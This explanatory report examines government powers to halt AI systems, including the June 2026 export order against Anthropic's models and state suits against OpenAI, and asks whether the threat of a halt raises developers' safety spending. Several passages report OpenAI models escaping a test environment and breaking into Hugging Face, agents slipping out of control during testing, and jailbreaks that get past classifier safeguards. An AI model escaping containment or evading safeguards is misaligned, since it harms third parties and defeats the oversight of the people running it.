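# Government power to halt risky technology, and its effect on how much developers invest in safety

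## What a government halt is and how it could change safety spending

A government halt stops a technology's funding, development, release or continued use, temporarily or permanently. Governments have halted lines of virus research, grounded airliners, closed nuclear reactors and taken driverless cars off the road, and since 2023 some have halted AI systems. A halt directly protects people from harm that the technology could cause in use. Supporters often argue that the possibility of a halt also has an indirect effect, because developers who fear one may spend more on safety to avoid it. This effect is much harder to establish because it depends on several assumptions, each of which could fail independently.

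A halt on a whole class of activity, whoever carries it out, is usually called a moratorium. A halt order is a binding instruction to one named developer or operator to stop. Before officials may issue one, the law normally requires them to make some finding, such as an imminent danger to life. This finding is called the trigger. Unless the halt is permanent, the developer must then meet a resumption condition, which is something it has to do or prove before work can restart. The trigger and the resumption condition matter a great deal for incentives because they determine what a developer can do to avoid or end a halt.

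### The stage at which a halt falls

The mildest halts withdraw government funding. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, but privately funded laboratories could still legally run them.

A halt on research or, in AI, on training goes further, because it forbids the work itself. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sought such a halt against OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology. The request followed a lawsuit that summer over an alleged connection between ChatGPT and a mass shooting, according to *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026).

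A government can halt a product at the release stage by withholding permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes "approval regulation", in which a product needs a licence for development, production and marketing. The builder of a nuclear reactor, for instance, needs one permit to construct it and another to operate it. Officials need no emergency order to stop a product under this system, and the developer carries the burden of proof. The United States has no general licence of this kind for AI models, but Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe ones.

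The last type of halt stops a service that is already running, like a product recall. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released, had this effect. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

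Choosing the stage at which to halt AI raises a technical issue that doesn't arise with aircraft or reactors. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running the finished model takes only a few. The model is a file, about one terabyte for the largest openly available ones, and a government that ordered every copy deleted could hardly prove to a rival state that none was left. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that states should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. The argument is strongest for models whose files have spread. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access over the internet can switch it off in an evening, but that would not disable a stolen copy.

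### Fines, lawsuits, disclosure and voluntary pauses

A fine leaves the product on the market, so a profitable company can pay it and carry on. A halt takes away revenue and, in a race with rivals, time, which may be worth more than any fine the law allows. A damages claim comes after someone has suffered harm, and the threat of one deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns (lawyers call such a company judgment-proof). A lawsuit can combine several remedies, but only a request for the court to forbid the activity is a request for a halt.

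A duty to disclose differs from a government power to halt. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, declares an intent "to create more transparency" and leaves developers to take due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Disclosure can still help officials order a halt later, by giving them evidence for any finding they must make first.

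A government request is not a halt, because it isn't binding. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and give customers access one by one (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). But a company that suspects an order will follow may treat a request much like a halt.

A developer's own pause is not a government halt, even when it stops the same work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether their written policies commit them to pause development when protections fall short. The top four scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or below. Companies can also withdraw their own commitments. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according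 to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Frontier models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers tend to use computing power as a proxy. Under SB 53, as National Law Review summarises it, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations a year later using between about 2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, well under the legal threshold. California's Department of Technology must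 review the definitions every year, which partly offsets the problem.

Developers use safeguards to keep such models from giving dangerous help. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a second program that checks requests and blocks certain kinds. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden capabilities. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and that it suspected no company could currently build a model that resists every narrow one. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is right about narrow jailbreaks, the effect of a government's power to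 halt models depends heavily on which kind of jailbreak triggers a halt.

### Why outsiders cannot easily see safety investment

Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and delay that a developer accepts to reduce the harm its technology may do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a concrete example. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then took several measures that no halt order required. It rebuilt parts of its research systems, stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded the automated monitoring of its models, which took computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the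 monitored models used to run.

Outsiders still cannot calculate a total from those disclosures. OpenAI did not say what share of its computing power the monitoring covers, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A 20 percent overhead would add 2 percent to all inference computing if the monitoring covers a tenth of inference, and 10 percent if it covers half. Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) estimated the computing cost of investigating the break-in at between $4 million and $15 million, and the cost of the delay is unknown.

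A developer's promise to invest in safety is a poor substitute for a record of what it actually spent. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which was meant to keep far more capable future systems under control. A year later Fortune (2024), citing inside sources, reported that managers routinely refused the team's requests for more computing power. The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. By that estimate, the team got at most a tenth of what was pledged, and the public learned of the shortfall only because insiders disclosed it.

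Asking the companies directly yields little more information. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute surveyed nine developers and asked how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose and that it cannot verify their claims, so it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Developers are also disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

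Another approach is to count publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, had a language model judge from each title whether the work concerned safety, and estimated the safety share over time. OpenAI's share rose and Anthropic's fell steeply, contrary to both companies' reputations. Readers soon pointed out that the count had missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. They also noted that the companies publish little of the work that makes their best models more capable, so most of the research in the denominator can't be counted. Finke called the link between his measure and what it was meant to capture dubious.

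Even with better disclosure, safety investment would be hard to define. Stronger isolation of research computers, for example, protects both the public from an escaping model and the company's trade secrets. How much of that spending counts as safety investment is a matter of judgement, and a company that wants to look careful has an incentive to count all of it.

### The claim in five steps

The idea that the threat of a halt raises safety investment breaks down into five propositions:

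1. The state has lawful power to halt the technology.
2. It would use that power.
3. A safer developer is less likely to be halted than a careless one.
4. Developers believe this, so that the threat is credible to them.
5. Their cheapest response is real safety, and not concealment, lobbying or a move abroad.

In an example with invented figures, a developer earns $10 million a day from a model and expects a halt to last twenty days, which would cost it $200 million. For $30 million, it can test the model longer and strengthen the safeguards, cutting the chance of a halt from 30 percent to 10 percent. This would reduce the expected loss from $60 million to $20 million, a saving of $40 million, which is more than the work costs.

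If a court has ruled that the agency lacks the power, or everyone knows its officials would never dare use it, the chance of a halt is close to zero with or without the extra work, and the $30 million buys no protection. If officials act on any jailbreak, however narrow, and every model has one, the risk stays at 30 percent whatever the developer spends. The managers may also skip the work because they don't believe the government is serious. If they think the work would cut the risk from 3 percent to 1 percent, they expect it to save only $4 million. Finally, if the developer could get the same reduction in risk by spending $5 million to keep the test results from officials, a company that looked only at cost would do that.

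On lawful power, Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the institutions needed to govern AI take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty may lack them. On the link between safety and halts, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the Commerce Department never published its criteria for restricting a model, so developers cannot work towards meeting them. The same commentary warns that companies may stop sharing what they find if disclosure can lead to enforcement against them, which would make concealment the easier response. Winter and Bullock add that overly strict rules may drive development to countries with less oversight. These are arguments about incentives, and they do not measure how often companies hide results or leave.

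A developer that wrongly believes a government's threat to halt its work is legally enforceable may spend on safety until a court rules otherwise. Developers also have other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits, reputation and fear of their own systems, so a rise in safety investment after a government threat does not by itself show that the threat caused it.

No single kind of evidence covers all five propositions. Statutes and court rulings help show whether a government has the legal power to order a halt and whether the trigger is related to the developer's safety, but governments may leave such a power unused for decades. Evidence of their willingness to use it has to come from case histories, which also show what ended each halt. These histories favour dramatic episodes, however, and rarely reveal what the same developer would have done without the threat. Economists can use formal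 models to work out when real safety is the cheapest response, but the models cannot confirm their own assumptions about costs and beliefs. Field studies of other industries come closest to measuring the whole chain, because researchers can compare many plants or firms before and after an inspection or a shutdown, but it is difficult to apply the results to a handful of AI companies. The AI record is the most direct evidence of what governments will do to these companies and how the companies respond, but the cases are few and recent, and the companies mostly don't disclose how much they invest in safety.

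## Powers in US law that could stop an AI system

No US statute gives officials a general power to halt AI models. An official who wants to stop one has to adapt a federal or state law written for another purpose, such as controlling arms-related exports, managing wartime production or preventing consumer fraud. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while President Biden's AI order was in force, surveys the federal options and concludes that the government could not build a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models from existing laws. A single halt requires less, because officials need authority over only one company for a limited time. The powers they might use differ in which stage they cover (training, release or users' access), what officials have to find first, and how quickly they can take effect.

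### Export control and the letter of June 12, 2026

Export control is the fastest of these powers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations restrict transfers of goods, software and "technology" with both civilian and military uses. The bureau normally works from a public list of more than 3,000 items, but it can also send one company a private notice, known to lawyers as an is-informed letter, that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule, and that the bureau had already used this method to block sales of advanced chips to China. Those earlier letters usually concerned dealings with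 specific trading partners, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The requirement covered even its own foreign employees in the United States, and it was imposed without a hearing or a judge's involvement. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide within hours.

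Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of the Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials relying on these provisions must find a security risk, but they don't have to find that the developer was careless or that its model has hurt anyone. A careful developer of a very capable model could therefore receive the same letter as a reckless one.

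Section 744.22 fits the June order badly. It concerns a defined set of countries, while the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce also never explained which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some basis, but it knows of no precedent for a licence requirement on these grounds that covers every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

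### Whether remote use of a model is an export

More fundamentally, the Commerce Department's export powers apply only to exports and similar transfers. Someone who uses a model through a web page never receives the model itself. To apply export law to that use, Commerce has to show that the model is a controlled item and that giving the user access transfers it.

The strongest candidate for the controlled item is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put certain weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it. The June letter instead named the models themselves. Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.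 The Reform Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary.

The second requirement is harder to meet. When a customer in Toronto uses Fable, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so the model doesn't cross the border. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce can use the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to them as an export to their home country. Whether the rule applies depends on what counts as a release. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code.

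Commerce's past advice also weighs against it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to remote access by foreigners. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown infers that Congress thinks the bureau currently lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt, and a vote in one chamber can't change what a 2018 statute means.

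Defenders of the order have two replies. One, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's outputs may themselves be controlled technology. If Fable writes working attack code for a foreign user, that code could count as information necessary to use a cyber weapon, and the user clearly receives it. This argument solves the problem of showing a release, but only for dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters let too many of those answers through, which was the fact the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review objects that the order targeted the models and did not mention individual outputs. It adds that an output nobody has generated yet is at most "potential access", which the bureau had said was not a release.

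The other reply is that users can distil a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract capabilities in this way, so access on a large enough scale may hand over much of what makes the model valuable. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An engineer can recover source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same logic, a chatbot's replies are not a release just because someone could distil a rival model from them. The distillation argument would also make every American company with foreign chatbot customers an exporter, because users can distil any commercial model to some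 extent.

Before the order's text was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review later judged the order's backing "novel and uncertain". But both accept that export law probably covers the weights and doubt that it covers ordinary use.

Export controls are also harder to apply to openly released models, because the regulations generally exempt software that its makers have published without restricting redistribution. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly invoke this exemption, though it fits a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download much better than one that keeps them on its own servers. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, similarly notes that people can use open-source software without the kind of transaction that investment and export laws regulate. Export controls are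 therefore strongest against models kept on their developers' servers, which the developers can already switch off.

Export law affects training mainly by restricting which staff can work on a model. A licence requirement on the weights would keep foreign researchers from accessing them, and Rozenshtein warns that these researchers may include the people needed to fix the fault that worried the government. On June 26 Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Citizens and permanent residents could have continued training throughout.

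### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the June order in court, and Anthropic did not join the suit. The San Jose firm builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asked the judge to set the order aside, and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Legion described the harm to its business as "existential".

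According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Its argument under the emergency powers act relied on an exemption for "informational materials", but Commerce had based its letter on the Reform Act, which has no such exemption. Legion's stronger argument is that the Reform Act and its regulations don't cover remote access.

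The case was still undecided at the end of June, by which time Commerce had begun to loosen the order. Courts generally dismiss a request to lift an order once the order is no longer in effect. An agency can therefore impose a short halt on doubtful legal authority and withdraw it before any court rules on whether it was lawful.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the President direct private industry in the interest of national defence. Congress last extended it through September 2026, so any later order depends on another extension. Under Title I, which contains the Act's strongest powers, the President can make companies put government contracts ahead of other work, which is routine in defence procurement. He can also require companies to accept contracts, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary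 or appropriate to promote the national defence. This standard is very loose, and official guidance extends national defence to include protection against cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes two ways this allocation power could, in theory, stop a training run. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or it could order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of developing dangerous frontier models. Neither would depend on where the model's users live. The memorandum describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive reading of the power that a president would be unlikely to try.

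Critics say the act is about production and gives no power to restrict it. The memorandum finds that argument legally dubious, but past uses of the act give it some support. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the act to speed up supplies of masks, ventilators and vaccine ingredients. Lawyers disagree about how often presidents have used the allocation power. The memorandum says they had not used it since the end of the Cold War, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says that both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies under Title I's broader powers.

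In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the act unless the company accepted Pentagon terms that removed contractual bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a reasonable case for changing the terms of sale, but a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain the model without its safeguards, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The act's vague wording could therefore support both an order to stop a dangerous model and an order to sell one with fewer restrictions.

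A company that disobeys an order under the act risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can grant within days.

Title VII of the act contains milder powers. Section 705 lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration used it to make developers report on training runs and safety tests. Section 708 lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects them from antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. The memorandum notes that developers could use it to agree to pause or slow training. The antitrust protection would remove one legal obstacle to a joint moratorium, but every developer would have to agree to take part.

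### Emergency economic powers and consumer protection

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury Department enforces most of the resulting sanctions, and its Russia sanctions already forbid certain cloud-based services. The act looks more promising than export law for cutting off foreign users, because officials need not prove that anyone exported a model.

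The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also has limits. Its Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), protects the flow of informational materials, which arguably include a chatbot's written answers. Harvard Law Review finds that an existing emergency declaration on information technology, Executive Order 13873, would be a poor basis for a halt because it concerns foreign technology coming into the country. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of the emergency tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the act. Rozenshtein links that ruling to the major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous wording. A president who used the act to run a licensing system for AI would invite the same objection. The president would also have little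 foreign interest to act on if a domestic company trained its model with domestic staff and money.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against purely domestic conduct. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts this power among the more promising existing ones. A deception case needs a misleading claim, such as a false statement about a model's safety. An unfairness case needs actual or likely substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Both tests suit a product already on sale better than a model in training, which has no customers yet. The commission also has to win an order through its own hearing process or from a federal court, so it can't stop a service immediately just by sending a letter.

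### Suits by state attorneys general

States have similar consumer laws, and two attorneys general have used them to challenge how OpenAI develops its models. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Its claims include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). On September 28, the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state cited OpenAI leaders' public support for slowing down and argued that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

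Florida's request goes further into development than the June export order did, but OpenAI could keep building models if it accepted outside guardrails. Of the measures discussed here, this would connect the halt most directly to safety work. The state still has to persuade a county circuit judge that claims largely about harm to ChatGPT's users justify control over models that nobody has used yet.

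California's case fits the development stage better because the alleged wrong happened during that stage. The state sued on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and tests models, and that it used an environment with exploitable flaws to test models it knew were dangerous. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing his investigation.

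The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants an injunction against the unfair practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had already published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

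The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. Counting misled customers instead could make the total far higher. The court-ordered changes matter most for OpenAI's research. The "abatement" in the complaint's title means removing the nuisance, which a judge could do by setting conditions on how the company tests its models, without stopping the work.

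The process has been slow. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. The state announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The suit followed seven weeks later. Commerce had taken two models offline with one letter, but California needed almost four months before it could ask a judge for anything.

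### A training run inside the United States

No existing power clearly covers a training run by an American company on American soil with American staff. Among federal laws, the allocation power in the Defense Production Act comes closest, but the government has never used it this way, and it applies only while an extension from Congress is in force. States can use nuisance and consumer law to address what happens during training, as California's suit shows, but they must prove their case, and California had a real break-in to complain of. An official who feared a run that had not yet gone wrong would have much less to show a judge. US law is therefore weakest before training starts, which is when Barnett thinks it matters most for governments to stop dangerous models.

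Legal analysis can establish what officials are allowed to order, but it does not reliably predict their decisions. In June, the Commerce Department made two models unavailable to all users worldwide, based on a reading of export law that its own published advice contradicted.

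## Court rulings that limit a government halt

Courts have ruled on very few orders to stop an AI system, so lawyers use cases about steel mills, oil rigs, asbestos and strip mines to judge whether such an order would survive a challenge. A developer can get an order lifted by showing that the government lacked the power or evidence to issue it, failed to follow the required procedure, or violated the developer's right to free speech. If the developer wins only on compensation, it gets money but the order stays in place.

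### Who may order a halt

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a national strike. His lawyers argued that the president had "inherent power" to prevent a catastrophe, and did not rely on a statute. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black wrote that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had voted down an amendment that would have allowed such seizures in emergencies. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called the act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

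Later courts have relied most on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the act, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the act went against Congress's will. A president who ordered a laboratory to stop training a model without citing a statute would be in the uncertain range at best. If Congress had already voted down the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models, the laboratory's lawyers would cite that vote, just as Justice Black cited the 1947 vote.

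The Commerce Department cited a statute for its June 2026 order against Anthropic, so a challenger would have to show that the statute doesn't authorize the order. The major questions doctrine would help the challenger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), judges applying the doctrine require "clear congressional authorization" and are most suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old law.

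*Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 decision against the emergency tariffs, gives the major questions doctrine less support than its result suggests. Six justices ruled against the tariffs, but only three of them used the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, since the power to "regulate" imports doesn't normally include the power to tax them. The majority's reasoning could even help a government that wanted to cut off a model's foreign users. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court said that the other verbs in the emergency powers act, including "prohibit", fit sanctions on foreigners and controls on Americans engaged in foreign commerce. Justice Kavanaugh had also pointed out in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The doctrine therefore seems more likely to defeat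 an order that halts a domestic training run under a law written for some other purpose than an order that restricts access from abroad.

### How good the evidence must be

Judges usually review a federal agency's decision under the "arbitrary and capricious" test. The agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made, but judges don't ask whether they would have made the same choice. The first deepwater drilling moratorium failed even this fairly lenient test.

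The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing eleven workers. On May 28 the Interior Department suspended all drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, which stopped work on 33 permitted rigs. Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium on June 22 in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010). Seven outside experts had reviewed a draft of the department's report that proposed a narrower moratorium, on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. Officials added the blanket moratorium afterwards, and the final report implied that the experts had endorsed its recommendations, though five of them publicly opposed the blanket version. The department also set the moratorium's threshold at 500 feet, a depth that appeared nowhere in its report. Feldman objected to treating all the rigs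 as dangerous because one had exploded. The department had not analyzed the danger from the other 33, most of which had passed inspection since the explosion, and it hadn't considered suspending rigs one by one until each met the new safety rules.

An agency that loses in court because of inadequate reasons can often reissue its order with better ones. The companies won fifteen days after the first of them sued, but the department withdrew the May moratorium and issued a second one with fuller reasons on July 12. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, then declined to rule on the merits of the first moratorium because it was no longer in effect. The government lifted the second in October 2010. Feldman held the department in contempt over it in February 2011, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011), but the appeals court reversed him the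 next year.

A moratorium on all frontier models because one had escaped its test environment would repeat the department's mistake in *Hornbeck*, unless officials could show that the other models shared the fault. An order against one model, backed by tests of that model, is easier to defend, but it can be challenged for singling out one developer. The Cato Institute objected in June that Anthropic was not alone in offering models with advanced hacking abilities, and that like cases should be treated alike. A judge applying the *Hornbeck* test could ask Commerce to explain why it treated similar models differently. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from this kind of review, so a company that gets an is-informed letter can mostly argue only that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. These letters are the fastest federal way to halt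 a technology, and judges are less able to check the evidence behind them than the evidence behind any other federal halt.

Congress can also make the test stricter. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all asbestos products after ten years of work and a review of more than a hundred studies. The Toxic Substances Control Act, under which it issued the ban, required "substantial evidence" and the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but objected that the agency had only compared ending asbestos manufacture with having no further regulation under the act. It had not calculated how many lives stricter workplace controls or warning labels would save, or at what cost.

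EPA's figures did not help its case. The agency expected the whole rule to save 148 lives, using the discounted count the judges preferred, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $3 million to $5.4 million per life. But the ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA replied that the pipe ban would save more people after 2000, when its calculation ended, but the Fifth Circuit refused to let unquantified benefits justify the ban regardless of cost. It also faulted the agency for ignoring the risk that substitutes might cause cancer too.

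After the ruling, EPA gave up trying to ban chemicals under the act, which people long regarded as a dead letter (Rothschild 2024, *Harvard Environmental Law Review*). Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

For AI, the case is mainly a warning to people who draft statutes. If an AI law copied the old statute's wording, then before stopping a model, officials would have to show that better classifiers, closer monitoring or limiting access to vetted customers would not be enough. They would also have more trouble calculating the benefits than EPA did, because asbestos had killed many people whom researchers could count, whereas most of the expected benefit of halting a frontier model lies in preventing events that have never happened.

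Judges require less of the government when it invokes national security. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on military use, the Pentagon decided that Claude was a supply chain risk and ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days. The appeals court in Washington upheld the decision two to one on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, which found "ample support" for the finding of risk. The industry group CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

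The ruling is only a rough guide to how courts would treat an order that takes a model off the market, because the Pentagon was choosing what it and its contractors would use, and Claude stayed on sale to everyone else. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had ruled that a separate designation of Anthropic, made under a different law, was unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

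### Whether a hearing must come first

The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, which normally means a hearing before the loss. The Supreme Court allowed an exception for emergencies in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). A 1977 law required federal inspectors to stop work at a surface coal mine at once if they found an immediate danger to the public, or significant and imminent environmental harm. Virginia mine operators complained that they got no hearing beforehand. The Court ruled that public safety justified acting first, because the law set specific criteria for inspectors and gave operators a quick way to challenge an order. An operator could ask the Interior Secretary for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. A stop order lapsed after thirty days unless officials held a hearing at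 or near the mine.

The lack of a prior hearing probably doesn't make an AI halt order unconstitutional if officials have evidence of an immediate danger. What happens in the days after the order matters more. In a statement the Cato Institute quotes, Anthropic accepted after the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Commerce had published no criteria for Anthropic to meet, whereas a mine operator in 1981 knew which condition the inspector had found and what would count as fixing it.

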